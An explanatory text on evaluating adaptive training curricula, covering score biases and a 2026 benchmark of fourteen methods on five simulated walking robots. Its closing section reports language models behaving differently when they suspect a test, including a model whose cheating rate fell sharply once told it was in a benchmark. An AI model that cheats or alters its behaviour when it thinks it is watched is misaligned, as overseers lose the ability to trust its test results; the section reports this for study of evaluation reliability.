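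Researchers often report a generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. A small gap does not always mean that a policy is good, because a policy that acts at random usually does equally badly on both sets and so has a gap of about zero. The gap also means little if the two sets offer different rewards. The 2023 version of the survey therefore recommends judging policies mainly by their test scores. The gap can then help to choose between policies with similar test scores, and it can be more important where predictable results matter more than high ones.

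The gap is even harder to interpret with an adaptive curriculum, because repeatedly choosing hard levels by itself lowers the training score. Measuring the training score on a fixed sample of levels avoids this problem.

### Scoring the worst levels

A policy can have a high average success rate and still fail every time on some levels. If it always succeeds on 90% of levels and never on the rest, its average is 0.9. One remedy is to average over only the worst quarter of levels, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In this example, that quarter is the 10% of levels where the policy always fails plus another 15% where it always succeeds, so the score is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

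Running a few episodes on each level, ranking the levels by success rate and averaging the lowest quarter gives too low a score for the worst quarter. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) showed this in a simulation that gave each of 2,000 levels a true success rate of 0.5 and ran four episodes on each. The score for the worst quarter should have been 0.5, but it was 0.19.

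The binomial distribution explains the figure. By chance, 1 level in 16 has no successes in four episodes, and 4 in 16 have exactly one. The lowest quarter therefore contains the 6.25% of levels with no successes and another 18.75% with one:

(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25) / 25 ≈ 0.19

The ranking selects levels where the policy was unlucky, so bad luck shows up in the score as poor performance. Running more episodes reduces this error only slowly, and with 40 per level the score would still be about 0.40.

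This bias can reverse a comparison. A policy that always succeeds on 85% of levels and always fails on the rest has a true score of 0.4, and its measured score is also 0.4 because its result on each level never varies. It would appear to beat the policy that succeeds half the time on every level, even though that policy's true score is higher, at 0.5.

To fix this, the designer runs two separate sets of episodes. They rank the levels on the first set and score the lowest quarter on the second, then swap the sets and average the two results. In the simulation, this gave 0.49.

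The repaired score can be slightly too high when levels differ in difficulty, because some easier levels fall into the lowest quarter by chance. For example, suppose the true success rate is 0 on a quarter of the levels and 0.5 on the others. If the levels were ranked using four episodes each, the repaired score would be about 0.08 instead of 0. Using more episodes for the ranking reduces this error.

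Chance also affects comparisons between two policies on individual levels. If two identical policies succeed half the time and each play 40 episodes on a level, their measured success rates differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate this expected difference for each pair of methods, so they don't mistake noise for a real difference in which levels each method can solve.

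### Fourteen methods on five walking robots

In October 2026, the same researchers published a benchmark that follows most of the steps above. They know of no earlier benchmark that compares unsupervised environment design methods on legged robots under a single protocol. The five simulated robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology.

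A level is a patch of ground with eight settings, such as its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. To control the difficulty d, the researchers shrink a randomly drawn level θ towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

The ground is flat at d = 0 and keeps its full features at d = 1. The policy receives commands for speed and direction but cannot see the ground. It succeeds if it gets a certain distance from its starting point without falling.

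Each method trained five policies per robot, one for each seed, for 350 runs in total. All runs on a given robot had the same number of simulation steps, 300 million for W01-TEK and about a billion for the others. Steps that a method used only to score levels counted towards this total, so ACCEL updated its Go1 policies on 786 million of its billion steps. The steps of PAIRED's second learner did not count, and PAIRED and its variants took nearly twice as long as the other methods.

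The tests used random levels at three difficulties and seven kinds of held-out structured terrain, including regular stairs, trenches and waves. For each robot and each set of test levels, the "top group" is the method with the highest average plus every method not significantly below it. The table shows how many of the 20 top groups each method belonged to.

| Method | Random levels, d = 0.25 and 0.5 (of 10) | Held-out terrain (of 5) | Random levels, d = 1 (of 5) | Total (of 20) |
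|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation, d = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy randomisation, d = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed randomisation, d from 0 to 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Terrain curriculum, Rudin and colleagues' rule | 6 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Robust prioritised replay, positive value loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust prioritised replay, learnability | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| ACCEL with larger edits | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
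| ACCEL with larger edits, learnability | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| ACCEL, scored by recent improvement | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| PAIRED | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PAIRED, protagonist imitates antagonist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIRED, each imitates the other | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| PAIRED's regret with ACCEL's edits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

No method was in the top group everywhere. The terrain curriculum, which moves a robot to harder ground when it succeeds, came closest, even though it needs neither a buffer of levels nor an estimate of regret. On every robot except Spot, the methods that did best on the worst quarter of levels at d = 0.25 were also in the top group for the average, so they did not achieve high averages by sacrificing performance on the hardest levels.

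A method in a top group may still be worse than the leader. On W01-TEK at d = 0.25, the version of PAIRED in which the learners imitate each other averaged a success rate of 70.3%, compared with the leader's 91.2%. The difference was not significant because PAIRED's results varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 26.4 points). Easy randomisation averaged 90.2% but missed the top group because its results were consistent enough to make the one-point gap significant. The same version of PAIRED led every test on Spot but succeeded on only 0.2% of Go2's levels at d = 0.25.

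The researchers also varied one feature at a time on otherwise flat ground, which revealed weaknesses that the averages had hidden. Go1 could climb stairs with a size-adjusted height of 3.0 cm at least half the time after uniform randomisation, and 4.1 cm after the terrain curriculum. It could not cross gaps wider than 2.7 cm with any method, though the generator could produce gaps of up to 6 cm. Go2 and Spot failed more than half the time at even the narrowest gap tested, whichever method was used.

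### What the results imply for adaptive selection

Many studies support adaptive selection by comparing it with uniform randomisation. The next table also compares it with the better of easy and mixed randomisation, neither of which responds to the learner. It shows success rates in per cent, using the best of the 11 adaptive methods for each test.

| Robot | Random, d = 0.25: uniform | Easy or mixed | Best adaptive | Held-out: uniform | Easy or mixed | Best adaptive |
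|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Go1 | 34.9 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 30.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| Go2 | 20.0 | 33.2 | 34.1 | 20.4 | 27.4 | 33.4 |
| Barkour | 20.9 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 22.3 | 34.2 | 45.2 |
| Spot | 14.9 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 11.8 | 23.2 |

On the random levels, the best adaptive method beat uniform randomisation by up to 39 points but never beat easy or mixed randomisation by more than 2.4 points. A designer could therefore get most of the benefit on these levels by including easier ground in training. On Go1, selecting among the same levels that uniform randomisation used, with prioritised replay scored by positive value loss, raised success from 34.9% to 45.9%, but training on easy levels without selection gave 61.6%.

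The comparison at d = 0.25 could be unfair because those levels resemble the easy training levels more than the uniform ones, but uniform randomisation also did poorly at d = 1, the distribution it had trained on. On Go1 it solved 3.9% of those levels, compared with 13.2% for easy randomisation and 19.1% for the terrain curriculum. As in Bono and colleagues' noisy games, training on exactly the test distribution did not give the best results, here probably because successes were too rare.

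The evidence for adaptive selection is stronger on held-out terrain, where the best adaptive method beat easy or mixed randomisation by 0.5 to 11.4 points. These margins somewhat overstate the advantage, because they compare the best of 11 methods with the better of two, and the winning method differed between robots.

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that scored best at d = 0.25 did not score best on held-out terrain. Methods that scored similarly on familiar levels could also differ widely on other terrain. On Barkour, the version of ACCEL that scores levels by recent improvement was 1.1 points behind the terrain curriculum at d = 0.25 but 12.7 points behind on held-out terrain. Showing that adaptive selection helps therefore requires a baseline with easy levels and a test on a different kind of terrain.

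The ranking of methods may not carry over to another robot either. At d = 0.25, the rankings on four robots broadly agreed, but the ranking on the fifth, Spot, was unrelated to them or reversed. All 14 methods were within 3.8 points of one another on Spot, so small differences determined their order.

The highest possible score also differs between robots. Some commands make a robot turn so much that even a perfect walker would end up too close to its starting point to succeed. A perfect walker would succeed on about 62% of Spot's levels and 95% of Barkour's. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore mainly compare methods on the same robot.

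Their study has other limits:

- All the runs used one learning algorithm, PPO, and took place in simulation. On Go1 and Barkour, the policies were still improving when training ended, so longer runs might change the order.
- The researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. Each top group involves 13 comparisons with the leader, or 260 in total. Even if all the methods were equally good, about 13 of these would be significant at the 5% level, and probably more, because the leader is by definition the method with the highest score.
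- Some methods differ from their published versions. For example, the one that uses learnability keeps a replay buffer instead of periodically testing a large pool of random levels.
- The policies cannot see the ground, whereas the guarantees for minimax regret assume that a policy can tell levels apart. Robots with cameras might benefit more from selection by regret.

### When a model suspects a test

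A language model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, which makes its test results a weaker guide to its behaviour in deployment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

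A designer can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by varying only the clue that reveals the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% of attempts. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and being told about a test may affect a model more than suspecting one.
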